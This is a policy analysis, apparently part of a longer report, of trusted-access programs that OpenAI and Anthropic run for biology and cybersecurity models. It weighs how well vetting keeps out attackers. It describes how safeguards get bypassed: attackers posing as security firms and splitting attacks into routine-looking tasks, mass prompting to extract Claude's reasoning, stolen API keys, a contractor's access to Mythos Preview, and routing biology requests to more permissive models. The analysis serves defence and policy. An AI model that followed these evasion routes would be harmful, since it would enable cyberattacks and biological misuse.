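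Early access also gives defenders less of an advantage in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it and send the fix to customers over the internet, but a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to be manufactured and given to people. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments were underprepared for Claude Mythos's hacking abilities, and that they should build equivalent defenses in biology before models with comparable biological abilities arrive.

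A biological attack requires a lot of physical work. A software exploit may run as soon as the model has written it, but a laboratory protocol does nothing until someone obtains the materials and carries it out, often over weeks or months. This gives suppliers, colleagues and the police time to notice, and many attempts will fail. However, Anthropic argues that materials are becoming less of a bottleneck as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and laboratories can buy standardized kits.

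Most people who work with pathogens professionally belong to an institution that supervises them. In the United States, for example, an institution that receives federal health research money for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee to review the experiments. Penetration testers have no equivalent oversight. A developer can use institutional oversight as evidence in its legitimacy review, but biosafety committees mainly guard against accidents and have little to do with computational biologists who do no laboratory work.

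### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI's oldest biology program, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. An institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety controls, security controls, and intended use. After approval, the models can give more detailed answers in dual-use areas. They still block answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

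Trusted Access for Biology Research is easier to apply for, because an organization can use an online form without an existing OpenAI account. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to act for the organization. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a software company would have to explain why it wanted help with virology.

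Approved organizations use OpenAI's mainline models, and only for the activities in their application. These can include vaccine development, genomics, public health work, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors' research on biotechnology companies.

The contract makes the customer responsible for much of the monitoring, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and a customer that breaks the terms must cover any resulting third-party claims. A drug company with a security department can meet these requirements fairly easily, but a four-person university laboratory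 would need its university to do most of the work.

The third program gives access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized life-science model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the model for organizations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research, and maintain strong security and governance controls. An OpenAI employee reviews each application, and institutions that OpenAI cannot admit now may be eligible later.

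OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits access requests to organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement, and states that buying a subscription or joining a workspace doesn't automatically grant access. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate Rosalind Academic Plan, which has its own checks. Approved institutions can use the model in ChatGPT and Codex, but API use requires separate approval.

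GPT-Rosalind reasons about molecules, proteins, genes and disease better than OpenAI's regular models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Approved users therefore get a more capable model, as they do with GPT-6 Cyber, and a dishonest institution would gain more from GPT-Rosalind than from a general model with looser filters.

Rosalind Biodefense offers the same model free for defensive projects. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the recipients as vetted developers and government partners. They may have an application that could use the model or be planning one. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists supported work, including disease surveillance, models of how epidemics spread, measures that don't involve drugs, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines.

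Selecting projects by purpose is a good idea because a lot of biodefense work requires little dangerous knowledge. A team that looks for outbreaks in hospital data or designs better air filters doesn't need to know how to make a virus more transmissible. Countermeasures are harder to separate from dangerous work, because vaccine developers may have to study how a pathogen evades the immune system.

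### Anthropic's program

Anthropic started with very broad default safeguards in biology and has since narrowed them. It defends the broad start by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the August update still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

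Professional biologists gained less from the update than the public did. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, also from August, describes a plan for principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, at academic and nonprofit institutions. Investigators whom Anthropic has verified can add the rest of their laboratory. Even verified laboratories had to use the less capable Opus models for biology and chemistry, because the Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development. Anthropic did not consider knowing who these scientists were and where they worked sufficient reason to unlock the restricted capability.

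Anthropic was setting up a separate program with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos models, and it had enrolled the first participants by August. The program is now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists it as one way organizations can get the November model.

Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Mythos 5.2 customers one field at a time, so a red team approved for cybersecurity would need a second approval to use the model for virology. The directory could mislead buyers because it describes Mythos 5.2 as lacking both of these Fable safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids all customers from working on biological weapons. Mythos 5.2 has the same price per token as Fable 5.2, but organizations must complete paperwork and wait for approval.

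*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company has added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict such research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026).

These cases are a problem for any tier that relies on credentials, since some of the people a developer should worry about may have valid ones. The cases don't prove malicious intent, because much ordinary research could also support a weapons program. Gounder stresses that Anthropic blocked the work without any law requiring it to.

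### Who can apply

| Program | Model | Who can apply | Can an individual apply alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | OpenAI models with fewer restrictions | Selected institutions with a service agreement | No |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Organizations | No |
| GPT-Rosalind research preview | GPT-Rosalind | Organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements, and US university laboratories through the academic plan | No |
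| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind, free through the API | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organizations | Unclear |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos | Organizations, according to TrustList | Unclear, since Anthropic speaks of "life sciences professionals" |

None of the five biology programs clearly accepts individuals, although both companies accept them for their lowest cybersecurity tier. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reports that ChatGPT refused to answer virology questions on a personal account and that the virologist's university had no institutional account through which to seek access.

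The university could apply without an existing account, but someone with authority to sign for it would have to accept the contract, including the promise to cover third-party claims. A single researcher may find it hard to persuade a university's lawyers to agree to this. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user had the impression that trusted access was available only in the US, or at least hard for individuals elsewhere to get. OpenAI limits the Rosalind Academic Plan to US universities, which may have contributed to that impression.

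Requiring institutional affiliation makes sense for someone who grows viruses, because that person needs a suitable laboratory anyway. The case is weaker for people who analyze genetic data on a laptop. Many of them have a legitimate need for access but no biosafety officer, and their work may involve little that would help an attacker.

### Models built for biology

The problem includes both general-purpose chatbots and the specialized models that biologists use. These specialized models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. University groups built many of them and put the weights online, as they do with other research software, so that colleagues could check and extend the work.

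*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that restrictions based on content work especially badly for such models. A filter can compare a proposed protein with known toxins, but it may miss a new threat that resembles none of them, because nobody can reliably predict from a sequence what an unfamiliar protein will do. The paper proposes a three-tier know-your-customer (KYC) framework modeled on anti-money-laundering rules for banks.

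In the first tier, research institutions vouch for their own members and are responsible for vetting them. The second tier screens the model's outputs for similarity to known dangerous sequences and for signs of dangerous function. The third checks for behavior that doesn't match the user's declared research. The second tier shares the weakness Feldman and colleagues identify in existing filters, so most of the additional protection has to come from the other two.

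An institution is well placed to vouch for its researchers, because a laboratory head knows whether a doctoral student works on influenza. But it also has an interest in getting them approved, so it may not look hard for reasons to refuse. A bank that neglects its know-your-customer (KYC) duties can receive a large fine. Unless a university faces a comparable penalty, such as losing access for all its staff, its vouching may become a formality.

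In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a proposal titled *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Under managed access, a tool's developer decides who may use it and on what conditions, which is close to what AI companies call trusted access. The paper relates the idea to existing practice in the life sciences. Biologists already accept similar restrictions on data. For instance, researchers must apply and be approved before they can get individual people's genetic records from dbGaP, a US government database.

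Managed access would be hard for many of these developers to run. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff to read applications and servers to host a model, while a university group may consist of a professor and a few students whose funding ends in two years. A shared service that vets users for many tools would help these groups and spare biologists from proving the same facts to each developer. However, someone would have to pay for it indefinitely, and a mistaken approval would give a user access to every tool in the system.

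No access program can do much about weights that are already public. Developers can still restrict future models and leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Axios reported that over 100 researchers from several countries want stricter limits on the sensitive biological data developers can use for training.

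Someone who has the weights can add missing data by training the model further. That used to require a specialist, but AI agents are changing this. The biodefense newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a small case study by GovAI, an AI governance research center, in which a non-expert used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to train Evo 2 further. The newsletter's author worries less about a complete beginner with a chatbot than about a clever person who gets an agent to adapt biological tools. One case can't show how often this would work, or whether the adapted model would produce anything that functions in a living cell.

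The case does give developers of general-purpose agents a reason to restrict them. If a biological model is public but hard to adapt, only the developer of the agent that adapts it can still refuse or ask for credentials. This protection lasts only until an agent with public weights can do the same job. A classifier would also have to recognize the dangerous part of a task that looks mostly like ordinary programming.

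### Orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis companies began screening customers and orders long before AI developers began vetting users. Under US guidance, if an order matches a sequence from a dangerous organism, the company should check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Compliance has been largely voluntary, and a few tests suggest that the screening has often been easy to get past.

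In 2006, the British newspaper *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name, a mobile phone number and a free email address. The supplier delivered it to a home in London. The piece was only 78 letters long, and the journalists had altered it to make it harmless, but even a quick check of the customer should have led the supplier to question the order.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt ran a much larger test in October 2023, with the FBI's approval, and described it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics on record, from 38 companies. They lightly disguised the orders and placed them for an organization that did no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the companies sent the DNA.

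This result is evidence about the whole process, not the customer check alone. If the disguise prevented a company's software from recognizing the sequence, the company had no reason to investigate the customer further. A tier that requires credentials only for certain topics has the same weakness, because someone who conceals the topic never reaches the credential check. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of this problem by vetting an organization before they relax any safeguards, but they still depend on classifiers to stop everyone else from getting the same knowledge from their public models.

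The test also shows that a careful company achieves little alone. Two of the 38 companies didn't send the fragments, but a real attacker could have ordered from any of the other 36. Frontier AI has fewer suppliers, so a common standard should be easier to agree on, at least among companies that keep their weights private.

### Clearance to work with dangerous pathogens

The US government vets people who handle the most dangerous pathogens more strictly than DNA companies vet customers. Since 2003, anyone who wants access to a "select agent", such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus, has needed a security risk assessment. The applicant's institution registers with the government, and the applicant submits fingerprints and personal details. The FBI then searches its records for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected involvement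 in terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years.

The FBI refuses well under 1% of the people it assesses. Employers have usually screened these scientists already, and people who know that a conviction disqualifies them probably don't apply, so the low rate doesn't mean the check is useless. But the FBI mostly looks for a disqualifying record and doesn't try to judge intent, so it will approve nearly anyone whose record is clean. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many of the approved people are dangerous.

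The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known case in which investigators suspected someone who already had clearance. The letters, mailed to news organizations and two US senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent them. Ivins had helped the FBI analyze the evidence. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

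If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he had expertise, an institutional affiliation and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and would have qualified for every biology program described here. The case does not directly test the present assessment, which began after the attacks, but Ivins continued to work with dangerous pathogens for several years after 2003 and would have had to pass it too. A panel of behavioral experts later concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from his security clearance if the Army had known about it. However, the panel was judging in hindsight, and many people with similar histories never hurt anyone.

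In response to such concerns, the government has since 2012 required institutions that hold the most dangerous select agents to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. The provisions on insider threats and reporting channels in OpenAI's biology contract have a similar aim. Colleagues may notice that someone has become erratic or is working alone at odd hours, which a developer can't see from a chat log. But this depends on their willingness to report a coworker, who may be using the model at home.

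### A laboratory trial with novices

How strict a biology tier needs to be depends partly on how much AI helps someone do harm. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

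Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the core set of tasks, about nine people in all, and the difference was well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

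The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks, so it supports giving the public ordinary explanations of basic laboratory techniques. Fewer people would then need a tier. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems, where novices with AI did about four times as well as novices with only the internet. Together, the results suggest that a lack of physical skill was a real obstacle for novices and that a lack of knowledge was becoming much less of one.

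The laboratory result is already dated, because developers have released several generations of stronger models since the summer of 2025. It also leaves out experienced biologists, the people biology tiers are for. A trained virologist already knows how to grow cells and may need help only with a difficult design or an experiment that keeps failing. AI could help that person a lot even if it does almost nothing for a beginner. A trial with experienced biologists would be more useful for deciding how closely to vet them, but it would be harder to run safely because participants could take what they learned back to their own laboratories.

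## How well tiers keep out malicious users

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows how many malicious users their tiers have approved, and the companies may not know either. Their guides to the cybersecurity programs don't give a false-acceptance rate, a count of refusals by reason, or the number of approved users caught misusing a model. In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, but gave no figure.

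The closest thing to a public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers in those cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with the newer Fable or Mythos. The only misuse of those two models it reports was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That case presumably involved Fable, which is public, because Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos.

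This is mildly encouraging, but mainly about Mythos. Until October, the Cyber Verification Program unlocked Opus and Sonnet models, the same families the hackers used. None of the hacking cases describes an attacker with approval from the program. But Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, and they include only what it detected, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attackers are. A dishonest red team would be among the hardest users to detect.

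A developer can count the impostors it catches, but it would have to estimate how many it misses. It could do this by paying testers to apply with false identities and invented companies, much as Edison and colleagues tested DNA suppliers. The estimate would cover only the tricks the testers thought of, but it would be far better than no estimate.

### A few attackers among many applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a tier and 20 of them are malicious. The check refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It therefore refuses 18 malicious applicants and admits two, but also refuses 499 of the 9,980 legitimate ones. Only about 3.5% of the 517 people it refuses are malicious.

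The check in this invented example is quite good. One applicant in 500 was malicious, compared with about one in 4,700 approved users. But a refusal is still very weak evidence against the person refused, because legitimate applicants outnumber attackers so heavily. The results depend on which number changes:

| Assumptions | Attackers admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious share of refusals |
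|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Check stops 99% of attackers | 0.2 on average | 499 | 3.8% |
| Check wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate applicants | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious | 20 | 490 | 27% |

The last row is the most worrying because the developer doesn't control how many attackers apply. A tier that unlocks a more capable model is more attractive to attackers, so more of them can get in even if the check stays just as accurate.

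Even two attackers matter, because one person can now do a lot of damage. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations in the spring of 2026 and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist used models that Anthropic offers to the public.

### When attackers try again

The example gives each attacker one attempt. If each attacker instead made five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting in at least once would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. About eight of the 20 attackers would then succeed, instead of two.

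Real attempts are rarely independent. The 10% figure could mean that two of the 20 attackers have documents good enough to pass every time, while the other 18 have no chance. In that case, reapplying with the same documents leaves the number admitted at two. The developer can also make later attempts harder if it recognizes a face, device or company it has already refused.

Attempts may also not be independent because an attacker can learn from each refusal and improve the next application. If the chance of success were 10% on the first attempt, 20% on the second and 40% on the third, the attacker would have a 57% chance of getting in within three attempts. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, so three attempts would take a little over two weeks.

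Attackers already learn this way when they probe a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes an AI laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Applications are slower and harder to automate than requests. Developers should preserve that difference by being careful about instant automated decisions and detailed explanations for rejected applications.

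### Which checks cost which attackers most

A check that stops a curious teenager may do nothing to stop an intelligence service, so a single false-acceptance rate would hide large differences between adversaries. The table shows roughly how the checks affect four kinds of adversary.

| Adversary | What they can already supply | What costs them most | Who may still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious amateur | A real identity | Identity proofing, because they have to give their name | Someone who borrows a friend's access |
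| Criminal group | Stolen identities, a newly registered company | Evidence from outside bodies, logins that resist phishing | A patient group that builds up a record |
| State service | Genuine passports, real companies, plenty of money | Checks on location, ownership and customers | A front company in an accepted country |
| Insider | Everything the tier asks for | Monitoring, seat limits, the employer's own vetting | Someone whose misuse resembles their job |

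Criminal groups pass identity checks as a business. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operation whose software signed up for accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, solved the puzzles meant to block bots, and passed automated identity checks. The operation then stored the verified accounts for later use.

The same operation also used honest people to pass checks. It sent victims to a copy of a company's verification page, which relayed everything they entered to the real page. Once a victim had passed the check, the criminals took over the verified session. Better forgery detection would not have helped, because the victims' documents were genuine.

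OpenAI's physical-key rule would block part of this trick, because the key won't work on a copied page. But criminals could open an account with their own key and trick someone else into completing only the identity check.

Evidence of past security work doesn't rule out criminals either. According to Anthropic, one extortionist claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, they could have shown a reviewer proof of these payments. A reviewer who called the two companies before the extortion demand might even have received a good reference.

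A state service can supply nearly any document a developer requires, so developers have to consider where an applicant operates and whom it serves. Anthropic's eligibility decisions weigh the risk that someone could force an organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria are sensible, though they will also count against some well-intentioned applicants.

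Some state-linked hackers look much like ordinary applicants. In one espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates studying computing in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. A similar résumé would probably help an applicant from a country Anthropic serves gain access.

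Insiders have already passed the checks, and their number grows with the number of approved organizations, even if every organization is trustworthy.

### Ways around the application

An attacker can get a restricted capability without applying for it, by using an approved person's account, getting in through a supplier, defeating the default safeguards on a public model, or using another developer's model. Attackers will usually take the cheapest route available. If a convincing false application costs $50,000 and a stolen login costs $5,000, doubling the cost of the application won't deter an attacker who can buy the login.

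Stolen access seems easy to get. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, and a group linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic notes that a stolen key can be resold, lets the thief run attacks at someone else's expense, and makes the activity look like the key owner's. This strongly supports Anthropic's decision to ban API keys in its tiers.

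Attackers also target suppliers. The Russian-speaking operation broke into an AI vendor's test environment, stole its keys, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs.

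Default safeguards can hinder misuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills to train its own model. It gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported region who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The classifiers confined them to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.

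In both cases, the user switched to something weaker and continued. An online platform for life scientists automated the switch. It served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the developer changed the software to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

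Many attackers don't need restricted capabilities. The hackers in Anthropic's report used public models to complete some breaches in two or three hours and steal data from thousands of organizations. Anthropic says none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. A tier can only withhold what the restricted model adds to the tools attackers already have, so even a perfect tier would not stop most of this activity.

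### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of restricted access happened outside the application process. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had seen.

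The group met in a private Discord channel to look for information about unreleased AI models. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. This evidence makes it very likely that the group had access, but doesn't establish how the group got it.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Bloomberg's account, summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was located online. It based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

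Anthropic confirmed much less, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). It wasn't yet clear which vendor was involved.

| | What Anthropic said | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | It was investigating a report of unauthorized access | A small group from a private forum |
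| How | The report concerned a vendor's environment | A contractor's access, plus a guess at the model's location |
| How far it went | No evidence of access beyond that environment or effects on Anthropic's own systems | The group also had other unreleased models, according to a person connected to it |
| What the group did | Not addressed | Used the model regularly, but not for hacking |

The last two points in Bloomberg's column come from people who had a stake in how the story sounded. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* adds that the group refrained from hacking partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. If so, the group's restraint is poor evidence of what the next group would do.

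Stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have prevented this, because the access came through a contractor working for Anthropic itself, according to Bloomberg. Knowing the model's web address should not have been enough to get in, since an address is easy to guess or leak. The system should have checked whether each person was allowed to use this particular model. The contractor might still have passed that check, but it should have stopped the contractor's friends unless they shared a login.

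Monitoring didn't end the access quickly either. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access to the model two weeks after the announcement. The group was apparently using it for harmless things, so a monitor that looks for attacks may have had nothing to flag. Detecting the group would have required checking users against a list of people entitled to access.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. He also concluded that China must already have got in if a random Discord group had. That doesn't follow, since the group had a contractor's help, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit a contractor too. The incident at least shows that limiting access to a few trusted companies can still let in many people.

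### False professionals and fraudulent accounts

Attackers often claim to be professionals because a model may then help them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive tests. It also broke the attacks into small tasks that each looked routine, and Claude carried out most of the work.

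Verification would have made the first part of this deception harder. The operators invented an employer by typing a sentence, but a tier like Red Team Access would have required a registered company, evidence of its work and a named person. A state service could still have set up a front company, but that would have taken time and risked exposure. Verification would have done less about the second part, because users need credentials only for tasks that the default safeguards flag as sensitive.

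In a more straightforward case from 2026, Anthropic found a user in China drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon while posing as a US defense manufacturer. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defense manufacturer. Checking the company's registration and the applicant's ID would probably have exposed the false identity or forced the user to steal a real manufacturer's. But Anthropic forbids weapons development for everyone, so a genuine American manufacturer should not have received this help either.

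AI companies that use fraudulent accounts to copy Claude are a different problem, because they rely on volume. They train their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, used a network of 5,380 accounts.

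Identity proofing should hinder this kind of operation more than it hinders a hacker who needs only one account. If a usable false identity cost $100, for example, the hacker would spend $100, while identities for a network of 5,000 accounts would cost $500,000. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to find 5,000 people or documents, and find replacements after every ban. Seat limits would help too, since a red team with 75 users has no obvious reason to send millions of requests a day.

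Anthropic already uses identity checks outside its tiers for this purpose. When an account shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that don't. Most other users don't have to verify. However, the check doesn't help when someone has stolen a genuine account, and many reseller networks use stolen keys.

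Bans may also be less effective than they appear. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that didn't store their data. Better identity checks on consumer accounts might have slowed the operator but not the users, who had never dealt with Anthropic directly.

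### What banks have achieved

Evidence from banking on know-your-customer rules is fairly discouraging. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of such money, probably closer to 0.2%.

The checks may prevent more crime than a low seizure rate suggests, because the rate leaves out criminals who gave up, moved less money or paid more to launder it. Nobody has a reliable count of those criminals. The rate also depends on the work of police and courts, not only banks. But if the checks were exposing most criminal customers, authorities would presumably be seizing much more.

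The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested customer checks more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing its owner, and emailed more than 3,700 incorporation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify the owner. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

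This is a problem for developers that accept a business registration as evidence, because the registration is only as reliable as the firm or office that handled it. The test also shows that practice can fall far short of a rule. An AI developer has a stronger motive to check carefully than a firm that sells anonymous companies, since misuse of its model could badly damage its reputation, but it also has an incentive to approve paying customers.

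AI developers can often read what a customer is doing, whereas banks mostly see names and amounts. But developers may have less time to notice a pattern of misuse, because a money launderer usually needs an account for months, while an attacker may need a model for only a few hours. The banking evidence is therefore more useful as a warning against relying on checks at entry than as a forecast of how many attackers an AI tier will admit.

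### Raising costs, leaving traces and buying time

Supporters of tiers can accept all of this and still argue that a tier may be worthwhile if it makes misuse harder, leaves evidence of who was responsible, and gives defenders time to prepare. On the first point, Wybitul argues that if a model refuses ambiguous questions by default, an attacker needs real credentials and can't get around the refusals just by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking parts.

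The evidence partly supports the idea that tiers make access harder for malicious users. Zhipu abandoned Fable, and the Russian-speaking operation spent effort on more than a dozen failed attempts to access an unreleased model. But AI is making deception easier, since the same models that write exploits can write fake company websites and test reports. The extra effort should discourage amateurs and small criminals most. It matters least to a state service, which may have the most to gain from a restricted model.

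The argument that verification helps investigators trace attackers is weaker. A verified name helps if it belongs to the attacker, but a stolen account leads investigators to the victim. Anthropic traced many of the operations in its report through what users wrote, the tools they built and the servers they used. In one case, it linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, although the team had hidden its location by connecting through rented servers. If developers are allowed to keep conversations and account data, these may therefore be more useful to investigators than passport photos.

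Verification is still useful after an attack. An honest customer whose account was stolen can help the developer work out when the theft happened, and a known company can answer for an employee. Audit trails also deter people who have something to lose. A penetration tester with a career to protect has much more reason to worry about them than a hacker in a country that won't extradite.

A tier gives defenders a head start, whose length depends on when attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached critical hacking abilities by August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI says Astra found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities while working on test exploits. Astra's arrival shows how quickly a second developer can catch up, but it didn't end the defenders' head start because Astra has its own safeguards.

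Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, could shorten the head start further. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but if it is right, a rival could get closer to Mythos's abilities by distilling a public model, without access to the tier.

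Even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them well. On April 21, the day Bloomberg reported the unauthorized access, Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An attacker who got the model the next day could no longer use those flaws against anyone who had installed the update. The tier could provide this benefit without keeping everyone out, as long as Mozilla got the model before a capable attacker found the same flaws.

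## Legitimate users who are refused, and the power of the developer who decides

Mozilla could fix those flaws early because it had access to Mythos Preview. Many equally honest defenders can't get comparable access. Some fail a check they should have passed. Others never apply because they live in the wrong country, work alone or use the wrong cloud service, and a developer that counts only refused applications will miss them.

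### Who can't get in

OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of the rules that keep people out of their cybersecurity tiers:

| Who is kept out | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| People in unsupported regions | No approval where Daybreak is unavailable | Anthropic may ban accounts created from unsupported locations |
| People without an accepted ID | Individuals must pass the identity check | No digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or photocopies |
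| People on free plans | Individuals need an eligible paid plan and a physical security key | Not available on the Free plan |
| Independent researchers who need an upper tier | Daybreak Red takes applications only from organizations | Red Team and Specialized Access are for organizations only |
| Small testing firms without certificates | No published list of evidence | Red Team Access requires outside recognition or, among other things, two certified testers |
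| Employees whose company hasn't applied | A company-managed account can't use the login setting that individuals need | An owner or administrator must apply |
| Customers on Amazon Bedrock | Available, with OpenAI's own approval | Only for organizations with a data retention exemption |

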